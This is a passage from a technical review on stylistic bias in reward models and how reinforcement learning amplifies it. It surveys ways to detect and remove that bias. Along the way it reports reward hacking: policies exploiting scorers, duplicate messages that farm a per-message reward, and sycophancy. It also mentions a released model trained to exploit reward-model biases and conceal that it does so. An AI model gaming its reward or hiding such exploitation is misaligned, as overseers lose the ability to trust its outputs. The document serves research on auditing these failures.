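The separate reward model was also vulnerable. It gave the policy that wrote gibberish more than twice the score of the pretrained model, although that may partly reflect how badly a pretrained model follows instructions. It did rank the two trained policies correctly, and Jia and colleagues say it resisted the exploit that inflated the WritingBench score.

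It is also unclear which change helped, because the two runs differed in the scorer, its training data and the algorithm. When Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison starting from a model they had already fine-tuned on examples, the two policies were much closer. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the judge in 28 cases and the other in 18, and rated them equal in 120. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly one time in five. The starting policy may have mattered as much as the reward, as with the copying summarisers of Ziegler and colleagues.

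### Prose that is hard to read

Training can also make prose so dense that it is hard to follow, though a reward model may not be the cause in this case. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and counted features that slow readers down in psychological experiments. These include rare word pairs, three or more nouns in a row, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living one, such as a conversation "eating its own tail".

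The nine most capable models all used rare word pairs and inanimate subjects more often than human writers did. Some of the other comparisons are less convincing because the human texts for chat were film subtitles, which differ from written advice in many ways. Clark and colleagues also didn't measure reading time or comprehension.

A second comparison controlled for content by translating each sentence into Japanese and back, which kept the meaning roughly the same but changed the wording. For nearly all the most capable models, the originals had more rare word pairs than the paraphrases, and most of the other difficult features followed the same pattern in chat and coding. Machine translation tends to make any text more ordinary, so part of this difference comes from the method. But the same procedure changed the Llama models' text much less, so translation can't explain all of it.

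Within the open Olmo family, the differences grew from the pretrained model to the chat model and again to the reasoning model. Clark and colleagues suspect that training with verifiable rewards caused this. Rewards based only on the final answer don't encourage clarity, and length limits encourage models to pack more into each word. They consider human feedback a less likely cause of this compression because it tends to reward longer answers. The Olmo results are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because the models differ in more than their rewards.

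To test the mechanism, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event could be expressed correctly in two ways, one usually slightly shorter than the other, much as English allows both "sure that she left" and "sure she left". The researchers varied the strength of a length penalty in the reward.

Without a KL penalty, even the weakest length penalty led every run to almost always use the shorter version. These policies dropped "that" regardless of context, whereas human writers leave it out more often when the next words are predictable. With a KL penalty, the preference grew more gradually. It also spread to expressions not seen in training that take an optional "that". It transferred much less to unrelated constructions, appearing in only one of four, and only without the KL penalty.

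In the runs with neither penalty, the reward favoured neither version, yet the final preference for the shorter one ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. This resembles genetic drift, in which a variant can take over a small population by chance although it brings no advantage. A style that dominates after a single training run may therefore have spread even though the reward did not favour it. Only repeated runs with different seeds can show whether the reward consistently pushes towards that style.

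## Detecting the bias in the scorer and the drift in the policy

A developer can test the scorer for stylistic bias before training and monitor the policy for stylistic drift during training. Testing the scorer takes fewer resources and lets the developer correct a bias before it shapes a policy. Monitoring the policy can catch drift from any cause, including styles that spread by chance or because they occur alongside rewarded traits, which no test of the scorer would predict.

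### Minimal pairs

The most direct test of a scorer uses minimal pairs, texts that differ in one property only. To check a translation scorer for a bias towards archaic English, a developer could follow these steps:

1. Sample translations from the policy as it stands before reinforcement learning, using the kinds of source text that training will use.
2. Have a language model rewrite each translation in archaic English and change nothing else.
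3. Have a bilingual reader, or a different language model, compare both versions with the source, and drop every pair whose meaning differs.
4. Score both versions against the same source sentence.
5. Subtract the plain score from the archaic score in each pair, and average the differences.

Suppose 200 pairs pass the check, the mean difference is 0.04, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the mean is $0.20/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.014$. The measured bias is almost three standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

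With $\beta = 0.01$, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of the style by $e^{0.04/0.01} \approx 55$, so a style that began in 2% of translations would appear in about 53% under the ideal policy. However, the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from 0.012 to 0.068, which corresponds to final shares from about 7% to 95%. The test therefore establishes that the bias exists but leaves great uncertainty about how much training would amplify the style. Detecting a smaller bias also requires more pairs. With the same standard deviation, a developer would need nearly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.02.

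A scorer with no average bias could still cause heavy drift under a weak KL penalty, so it helps to look at the whole distribution of score differences as well as the average. Suppose each source sentence has just one plain and one archaic translation, and the spread of 0.20 reflects real differences in how the scorer treats different sentences. With $\beta = 0.01$, the ideal policy would nearly always choose the archaic version when its score is higher by clearly more than 0.04, and almost never when its lead is clearly smaller. If the differences follow a normal distribution around zero, about 42% of translations would be archaic.

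Whether a test detects a bias also depends on the prompts. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, for seven formatting preferences. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. Likewise, a test on sentences from novels might miss a bias that appears only in instruction manuals.

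### Rewriting twice

Language models seldom change only what they were asked to change. A model that rewrites a translation in archaic English may also correct a typing error or smooth a clumsy phrase, and the scorer may reward the correction. The test would then indicate a bias towards archaic English that doesn't exist.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The language model first turns the plain translation into archaic English, then turns the result back into plain English. The comparison uses the two rewrites and leaves out the original, so both texts have been through the rewriter. These are constructed scores for one sentence:

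| Version | Register | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | Plain | 0.82 |
| First rewrite | Archaic | 0.88 |
| Second rewrite | Plain | 0.86 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an apparent bonus of 0.06. Comparing it with the second rewrite gives 0.02. The remaining 0.04 is what the scorer paid for the tidying. For $n$ plain originals $y_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\, r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, \text{archaic})\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i, \text{archaic}), \text{plain})\big) \Big],$$

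where $\mathrm{Re}$ is the rewriting step. For originals that are already archaic, the order of the rewrites is reversed. The two sets of originals can give different answers, and a scorer might well reward adding archaism to plain prose more than it penalises removing it from a medieval chronicle.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, corrected the errors without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is that the vowel lowers the score by two points. The double-rewrite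 estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is correctly zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

For several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of the preference for length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general claim, because Stiennon and colleagues found a length bias using edited summaries, not averages over a dataset.

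Rewriting each of 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so rewriting a few hundred translations would cost about a dollar. A bilingual check of their meaning would cost far more.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the style. Archaic English could violate the first assumption. A language model that writes fluent modern English may misuse "thee" or pad the sentence with flourishes, and these faults appear only in the archaic version. The measured difference then combines the effect of the archaic style with the effect of these faults, which could hide a real bias. Using rewriters from several companies helps, as long as they don't make the same mistakes. Reber and colleagues also caution that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a policy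 trained with that model.

### Regression on text features

A developer who wants to check many features at once can label existing texts and fit a regression to their scores. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with 160,800 pairs of dialogues from a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features, and the researchers fitted

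$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{k} w_k\, f_k(t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_k(t)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. The constant $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two dialogues in pair $i$ have in common, mainly the prompt, and $w_k$ estimates how many points the feature is worth when the other labelled features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared an open reward model before and after its training on this dataset. The value of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, while the value of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Eloquence is the closest of the 19 features to a literary register, and they class it among the features that a reward model learns by accident. Even though developers had trained the model for safety and helpfulness, its bonus for eloquence was still about 39% of its bonus for harmlessness.

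Regression needs no rewriting, so it avoids the rewriter's side effects. But it can't separate the effect of a labelled feature from that of an unlabelled one that accompanies it. If eloquent answers also tend to be better reasoned, and nobody has labelled reasoning, part of the 0.81 is due to the reasoning. Regression also can't separate the effects of features that nearly always occur together, so the researchers removed the features that the others predicted too well. Finally, it can't show how the reward model treats a style that is missing from the texts, as when a preference dataset has no archaic answers.

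Regression is therefore more useful for deciding which stylistic biases to test than for measuring them. A large coefficient for eloquence gives a developer good reason to build minimal pairs that differ in eloquence.

### Biases that nobody has named

Minimal pairs and regression can only test features that someone has already named. This is a serious limitation because the habits that cause trouble are the surprising ones. A developer auditing the Nerdy reward would have had no reason to test for goblins before a safety researcher at OpenAI noticed them.

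Researchers can look for bias in the rating data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) converted the two answers in each comparison into vectors and subtracted one from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder to represent each difference with about four of 32 features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then used regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices, after controlling for length. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing.

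The search found conflicting register preferences that nobody had specified. Informal language or slang raised an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points among Reddit users, while a neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. If a developer mixes such datasets, the register that the reward model scores higher may depend on which dataset contributed more comparisons.

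Movva and colleagues note that these are correlations, and that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choices. The search is therefore useful for predicting what a reward model might learn. However, its 32 features could easily miss a rare style, and searching the ratings cannot reveal preferences that come from the base model or from kinds of text the raters never saw. *UNMASK* (2026) describes another search of preference data, which recovered known patterns in length, formatting and refusals that had not been specified in advance. This is encouraging, but known patterns are also the easiest to recognise in the results.

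Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy looked for biases in the reward model itself. They showed a language model sets of answers with their scores and asked which features were more common in the high-scoring ones. Another model rewrote answers with and without each suggested feature. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answer to be worse. The researchers then had a language model write variations on the most promising features and repeated the process.

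The variations led to their strangest discovery. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typing error, which started this sequence:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge's preference for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

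The reward model penalized the original errors, so the initial guess was wrong, but the search still found a real bias. The researchers took 17 candidate biases, from seven of the 20 topics, to a final test with new prompts and three different rewriters. Ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model and checked whether the first step would suggest them. It did so most reliably when the sampled answers included a fair share both with and without the feature. It could easily miss a style that appears in 2% of samples, even though training can amplify a style that rare.

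Their definition also excludes many stylistic biases, because it counts a feature as a bias only if the judge prefers the version without it. If an archaic translation and a plain one are equally good, a fair judge has no preference, so the reward model's bonus for archaic language doesn't count. Worse, if the judge shares the reward model's preference for literary prose, the search treats the feature as an improvement and discards it. Heilig's experiments with literary nonsense suggest that this is a risk with some judges. A developer looking for stylistic drift should therefore keep the features on which the judge is neutral and have people review those it favors.

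He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. They tested each explanation by adding the supposed feature to the losing answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the winning one, which should lower its score. They used the results to train the explainer. From 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, they found six suspicious preferences. One was for what they call a "polished prestige style", which is about as close as automated searches have come to finding a preference for an elevated register. Their example changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".

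Only 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. Passing on a single pair is weak evidence, because an edit with no systematic effect still moves the score in the expected direction about half the time. The same reward model also seemed to favour plain, direct, unembellished answers. The two descriptions may refer to different things, since a short answer can use formal words. But a developer who read only one could misjudge how training would change the policy's style.

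Detecting bias by looking inside the reward model has been harder. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gave its method little chance of finding spurious features without guidance, and Wang and colleagues had little success with a similar approach in early experiments. Better comparisons between methods would require scorers or policies with known biases. To test auditing methods, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a language model trained to exploit reward model biases and conceal that it does so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

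### Best-of-N as a rehearsal

A bias in the scorer matters only if the policy writes text that triggers it. Wang and colleagues note that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because it is very unlikely to produce the text that triggers them. An ordinary chatbot, for example, is unlikely to write triple spaces very often.

Best-of-N sampling tests the scorer and the policy together without changing any weights. The developer has the untrained policy write, say, 16 translations of each of 1,000 sentences, keeps the highest-scoring translation of each, and compares the style of these winners with the style of all the samples. In the running example, 2% of translations are archaic and the scorer gives them a bonus of 0.02. If quality varies normally with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 38 of the 1,000 winners (3.8%) are archaic, compared with the 20 expected without the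 bias. The difference is about four standard errors, so the test would probably reveal the bias. With 64 translations per sentence, the archaic share of winners rises to about 4.7%.

These figures also show why the rehearsal is a poor guide to the final size of the drift. When no scores tie, selecting the best of $N$ moves the output distribution away from the reference policy by a KL divergence of

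$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Picking the highest-scoring of 16 samples gives a KL divergence from the untrained policy of about 1.8, and picking from 64 gives about 3.2. The two final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues had KL divergences of 14 and 18, and reaching 14 by selection would take more than three million samples per prompt. Selection therefore resembles an early stage of training. It can't show a style growing from one update to the next, or spreading through shared weights from novels to instruction manuals. It also misses any style that doesn't appear in the untrained policy's samples.

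It also can't distinguish a biased scorer from hitchhiking. The drift warning is correct in both cases, but a minimal pair test is needed to show whether the scorer is biased.

### Predicting the result from earlier policies

A laboratory that has already trained several policies from one starting model may be able to combine them to predict the next one. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from the exponential formula. If policy $\pi_k$ is optimal for reward $r_k$, then the logarithm of $\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ equals $r_k/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. So if a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$, the ideal policy for it is

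$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha_k}.$$

Suppose one earlier policy, trained on formality, multiplies the odds of an archaic translation over a plain one by ten. If the new scorer gives formality a weight of 0.5 and no other component affects archaism, the odds grow by a factor of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, which raises the share of archaic translations from 2% to about 6%. The developer could read sample translations from the combined policy before doing any training.

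Nobody knows the weights in advance, so the researchers score a small set of answers with the new reward and estimate the weights by regression. They also calculate a coverage score, which measures how well the earlier policies' changes in probability explain the new reward on answers left out of the regression. To generate text, they combine the policies one token at a time, which only approximates the formula.

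On mathematics problems, with rewards that mixed correctness and length, the predicted policies came within 1.3 percentage points of the actually trained ones in accuracy and within 15 tokens in average length. The best single earlier policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. Policies were harder to predict for new rewards that weren't mixtures of the old ones. A prediction counted as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was also no closer to the trained policy than the untrained model was. By that standard, 3 of 23 predictions with good coverage failed, as did 15 of 27 with poor coverage.

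The length result is relevant to style, but length was part of the reward. Hamidieh and colleagues say that previews would be most useful for effects the reward doesn't measure, and they haven't tested whether the method predicts unintended ones. A small bonus for archaic English would explain little of the variation in scores, so the regression could miss it even if coverage looked excellent. When the researchers built predictions from policies trained with DPO on fixed answers, the combined policy often reached the right reward without writing like the trained policy, which would especially mislead anyone counting styles. Most of the policies had only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works for large ones.

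### Counting styles during training

Once training starts, the developer can set aside a few hundred or thousand prompts, have each saved version of the policy answer them, and count how often the suspect style appears. Having the reference policy answer the same prompts shows how common the style was at the start and keeps a change in the prompts from being mistaken for a change in the policy. The developer should count regularly because a style can appear and then disappear during training, as classical Chinese did in DeepTrans.

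A word list is enough to count mentions of goblins. To measure archaic English, a developer would probably also need a classifier, since a list that contains "thou" and "hath" misses the inverted word order of "did he await". The developer must also keep the same word list and classifier throughout, because a change in their error rate can look like drift in the policy.

False alarms increase with the number of traits and checkpoints. Tracking 50 traits across 20 checkpoints involves 1,000 comparisons, and at the usual 5% significance level about 50 would appear to show a change even if nothing had changed. Using a stricter threshold, or retesting each flagged trait on a second sample, removes most of these. Longer answers also cause false alarms, because they have more chances to contain any given word. Counting occurrences per 1,000 words corrects for this, although the share of answers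 containing the word is closer to what a user notices.

A style can take over by chance, as it did in some of the runs by Clark and colleagues, so even a genuine change doesn't show that the scorer caused it.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

GRPO training already produces the data for a better test of the reward's role. Within each group, a developer can subtract the average score of answers without the feature from the average score of answers with it, then average this difference over all groups that contain both. OpenAI's goblin audit relied on this kind of comparison. The test needs almost no extra computation and uses the policy's real outputs instead of artificial rewrites.

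Such groups can be scarce. When 2% of translations are archaic, about 149 of every 1,000 groups of eight qualify, which may be enough to detect a large bias but not a bonus of 0.02. A developer who waits until nearly every translation is archaic loses most of the evidence.

Combining this comparison with minimal pairs helps distinguish a biased scorer from hitchhiking. Suppose archaic translations score 0.05 higher than plain ones in the same groups, but rewriting them in plain English, with the double-rewrite correction, lowers their scores by only 0.02. The style itself accounts for 0.02 of the difference, and the other 0.03 comes from something that accompanies it, such as accuracy.

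### Human ratings and a second scorer

Human ratings can show whether a rising score still reflects better text. The developer shows people pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from the reference policy, without saying which is which. The developer then asks which answer they prefer and compares their choices with the reward model's predictions. If the current policy's answers score 1 point higher on average, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose them roughly 73% of the time. If people choose them only 60% of the time, the reward model is overestimating the improvement.

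The gap doesn't identify the reason, and it won't appear if the raters share the reward model's preferences. Some habits annoy people only when they recur, so showing raters 20 answers from the same policy together would help. Asking bilingual readers directly whether each source sentence called for archaic English would also help. Such ratings are expensive to repeat at every checkpoint, because distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split, with an 80% chance of success, takes nearly 800 independent judgments.

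A second scorer is cheaper and can rate every checkpoint. If the training scorer's average rises while the second scorer's stays flat or falls, the developer has a reason to read the outputs. COMET-Kiwi's low scores for DeepTrans were a useful warning of this kind. Such a warning may be false, since the second scorer might be worse at recognising real improvements.

The second scorer should come from a different base model, because reward models inherit preferences from their base models. Choosing a different developer doesn't guarantee a different base. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, two of the reward models that Christian and colleagues analysed, came from different developers but were both built on Google's Gemma 2. Skywork also offered a reward model built on Llama 3.1, so two scorers from the same developer can have different bases.

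Even a reward model with a different base may not help when many reward models share the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with a bias towards the styles of particular language models.

*SEAL* also provides evidence that separately trained models can disagree with people about the same texts. The reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no part in training it, agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after its training on the dataset, but in only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous or noisy human labels, so both models may sometimes have been right. Either way, agreement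 between two scorers is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. A developer checking for a particular style can learn more by scoring the same minimal pairs with both.

### Searching the policy's outputs

A developer who doesn't know which style to count can search for whatever has changed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fed texts to a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used a sparse autoencoder to record which of about 61,000 labelled features each text activated. Subtracting each feature's frequency in one set of texts from its frequency in another gives differences that can be ranked. A developer could compare answers from the current policy and the reference policy this way to list candidate styles without anyone having to propose them first.

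To test the search on known differences, the researchers had one model answer the same questions in different tones. They gave each of the top five differences a 1 if it matched the real one, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was unrelated, and the average was 0.8. They also compared the language model Vicuna with LLaVA-Next, a model for images and text that its developers made by fine-tuning Vicuna. The search found stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" that made no sense in context, and a judge confirmed that they were 8.6 percentage points more common after fine-tuning. Asking language models to find differences directly cost two to eight times as much as the search.

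Labels can be indirect, however. When the model answered in an organised tone, one of the top features was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material. A similar search might label archaic English as "religious texts" or "Victorian dialogue", and someone would still have to read the outputs to understand the change. Jiang and colleagues can also find only differences that their autoencoder has a feature for.

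Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used such a search to follow a real training run. They trained Qwen3-235B using GRPO without a KL penalty to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over territory. The model was rewarded mainly for gaining territory, with small rewards for sending messages and penalties for misusing tools. The researchers ran the transcripts through a Gemma model and looked for features whose activity rose or fell over 25 training steps. A language model then grouped related features and described what they had in common.

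The search found that the policy's references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles became more common during training, and that some rose sharply at step 13. Counts of related keywords confirmed the trend. The reward did not specifically encourage this imperial tone, and the researchers had not told the search to look for it. Of the searches that don't start from a named feature, this one has come closest to catching the kind of drift in the running example. The researchers found the tone in a single successful run, so it is unclear whether it helped in negotiations, accompanied moves that did, or spread by chance.

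They also tested whether knowing about a feature helped language models tell early transcripts from late ones. It did for 26 of the 29 groups of features, compared with 3 of 14 hypotheses that a language model had drawn from summaries of the games. This success rate may be too high, because one of the two transcripts in each comparison came from passages where the feature was active. When both passages were chosen at random, individual features still improved accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 8 under the original method.

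People found the results harder to use. In a study with 32 participants, the description of imperial role-play improved their accuracy by 35 points, but a description of switching into foreign languages reduced it by 28 points, partly because many of the passages they saw contained no foreign language. Testing all 262,000 features at the 5% significance level would flag about 13,000 by chance, so each flagged feature needs to be checked on fresh text.

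A developer can also look for drift in the policy's internal activity, but the features used to measure it may change as the policy does. To prevent this, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trains one sparse autoencoder on internal activity from the base model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature corresponds to the same direction throughout. The separate reader models used by Jiang et al. and Yan et al. avoid the problem because they stay fixed and take only text as input.

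Some discoveries still depend on a person reading the outputs. The Diplomacy search flagged duplicate messages, which made sense because each message earned 0.02 points. While checking these messages by hand, Yan and colleagues noticed that the policy had also started writing duplicate entries in its private diary, even though diary entries earned nothing.

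## Removing a stylistic bias

A developer who has measured a scorer's bonus for a style can remove the bonus, either by subtracting it from the reward or by changing the scorer. The developer can also keep the scorer and limit how far training moves the policy. Each approach has drawbacks, and removing one bias can make another worse.

### Penalising the trait

In the running example, the developer could subtract 0.02 from the score of every translation that a classifier labels archaic. This avoids retraining the scorer, but the penalty has to be accurate. With $\beta = 0.004$, the uncorrected bonus raises the archaic share from 2% to 75%. A penalty of 0.03 would overshoot by 0.01 and cut the share to less than 0.2%, so the policy would hardly ever write archaic English, even when translating a medieval chronicle.

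Length penalties have had mixed results. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) reviews 30 works on correcting such biases. In one, a length penalty lowered a summarisation policy's win rate from about 56% to 45% at one setting of $\beta$. The paper also cites a test in which policies trained with a length penalty became too quick to refuse requests.

### Changing the preference data

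Adding ten comparisons that the plain version wins would cancel the raters' 55-to-45 preference for archaic wording. Adding 50 would make the count 95 to 55 in favour of plain English and create a reward gap of 0.55, a stronger bias than the original.

Developers can make such comparisons by rewriting the losing answer to contain the unwanted feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs like these, mixed with ordinary comparisons to limit side effects. Miscalibration, their measure of disagreement with human judgments, fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but only 3.4% for length. In work by He and colleagues, a judge also had to confirm for each pair that the original winner was still the better answer and that only the rewritten loser showed the bias.

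Balancing existing data is cruder. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues review, balancing the lengths of winning and losing answers lowered a reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so balancing lengths can also discard evidence about quality.

Other methods change how the reward model learns from its data. ODIN trains one output layer to track length and another to be uncorrelated with length, then discards the first. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests a more general method on preference data deliberately contaminated with a sycophantic phrase. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, particularly when contamination was heavy.

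### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can strengthen the KL penalty without knowing what the bias is. In the example, doubling $\beta$ from 0.004 to 0.008 cuts the final archaic share from 75% to 20%. But if quality follows a normal distribution, doubling $\beta$ also halves the average gain in quality under the ideal policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a policy kept closer to its starting point is still optimising a flawed reward.

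*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the KL penalty significantly reduces reward hacking but also lowers performance. But in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against an LLM judge with KL weights from 0 to 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking when a stronger model graded them. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies verifiable rewards, raising the KL weight $\beta$ to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% and cancelled a reduction in reward hacking that training had produced.

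Some developers loosen the penalty during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering $\beta$ in steps worked better than a fixed value, and that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one worked better still. Both changes could worsen a stylistic bias. If the reference policy is replaced after each round, the ideal solution after $i$ rounds multiplies the odds of a style by $e^{ib/\beta}$ instead of $e^{b/\beta}$.

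Stopping training early has much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. It works best when the style spreads after most of the real improvement has occurred. This was not the case in DeepTrans, where the classical Chinese style faded later in training.

### Filtering reused outputs

Filtering keeps one model's stylistic bias out of the next model's training data. Suppose 10% of the translations set aside for fine-tuning are archaic. If a filter removes 90% of those, about 1.1% of the remaining data is archaic. But if the scorer still gives archaic translations a bonus, another round of reinforcement learning with $b/\beta = 5$ would raise the share to about 62%.

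A filter also discards legitimate uses of a style. OpenAI used a filter for creature words and also removed the reward that encouraged them, so its account doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

### An audit of five reward models

Fein and colleagues looked for biases in five open reward models and tried to remove those biases without retraining the models. Three models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. The Allen Institute for AI made the fourth, and the fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

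To test for length bias, they used grade-school maths problems. Each reward model compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, then with a verbose version of the correct one, at about 477 words. An unbiased model would choose the correct solution equally often both times. The last column shows the effect of their correction, described below:

| Reward model | Chose concise correct solution | Chose verbose correct solution | Chose verbose correct solution after correction |
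|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so it appeared to succeed with verbose solutions because of their length. The four newer models were instead biased toward shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this curation overcorrected.

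Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. All five models also responded to an answer's position in a list. Sycophancy persisted too, with models siding with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

The audit also found a preference for the styles of particular language models. For each of ten models $m$, the researchers calculated $s_m$, the average log-probability per byte that the model assigned to an answer, and compared it with the median for the other nine:

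$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m} s_k.$$

A high value means the answer is unusually typical of model $m$. They correlated this value with the reward across 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

The reward model's own base model doesn't fully explain this preference. The smallest Skywork model, built on Qwen3-0.6B, had a correlation of −0.05 for its base model's style and 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B's. The researchers suspect that reward models pick up styles common in their preference data. The correlations don't prove a stylistic bias, since answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B may also have been better.

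### Removing a direction inside the reward model

The correction, called mechanistic reward shaping, acts on the list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$ that a reward model computes just before its output layer. To find the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that represents hedging, the researchers ran the same answers through the model with and without a hedge. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one, which gave a direction $\mathbf{p}$. They then removed that direction from every new answer:

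$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the correction removes the entire component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{p}$. If the output layer multiplies $\mathbf{h}$ by weights $\mathbf{w}$, the score changes by $-\alpha(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})$. Suppose archaic translations lie 0.4 further along $\mathbf{p}$ than plain ones, and $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p}$ is 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction removes the archaic translations' bonus of $0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$, along with any information about quality that lies in the same direction.

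The correction greatly reduced the length bias in four of the five models and brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero. When the researchers removed the length, position and hedging directions together, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They tested only whether the loss was under five points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The measured loss of less than one point is better evidence that the correction reduced accuracy only slightly.

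Complete removal can help one reward model and harm another. When the researchers attached a confidence rating to each answer, the rating that Skywork-Llama-8B favoured correlated at 0.35 with whether the model had identified the right answer. Removing the confidence directions completely lowered this correlation to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, complete removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. The strength of removal therefore needs to be set separately for each reward model.

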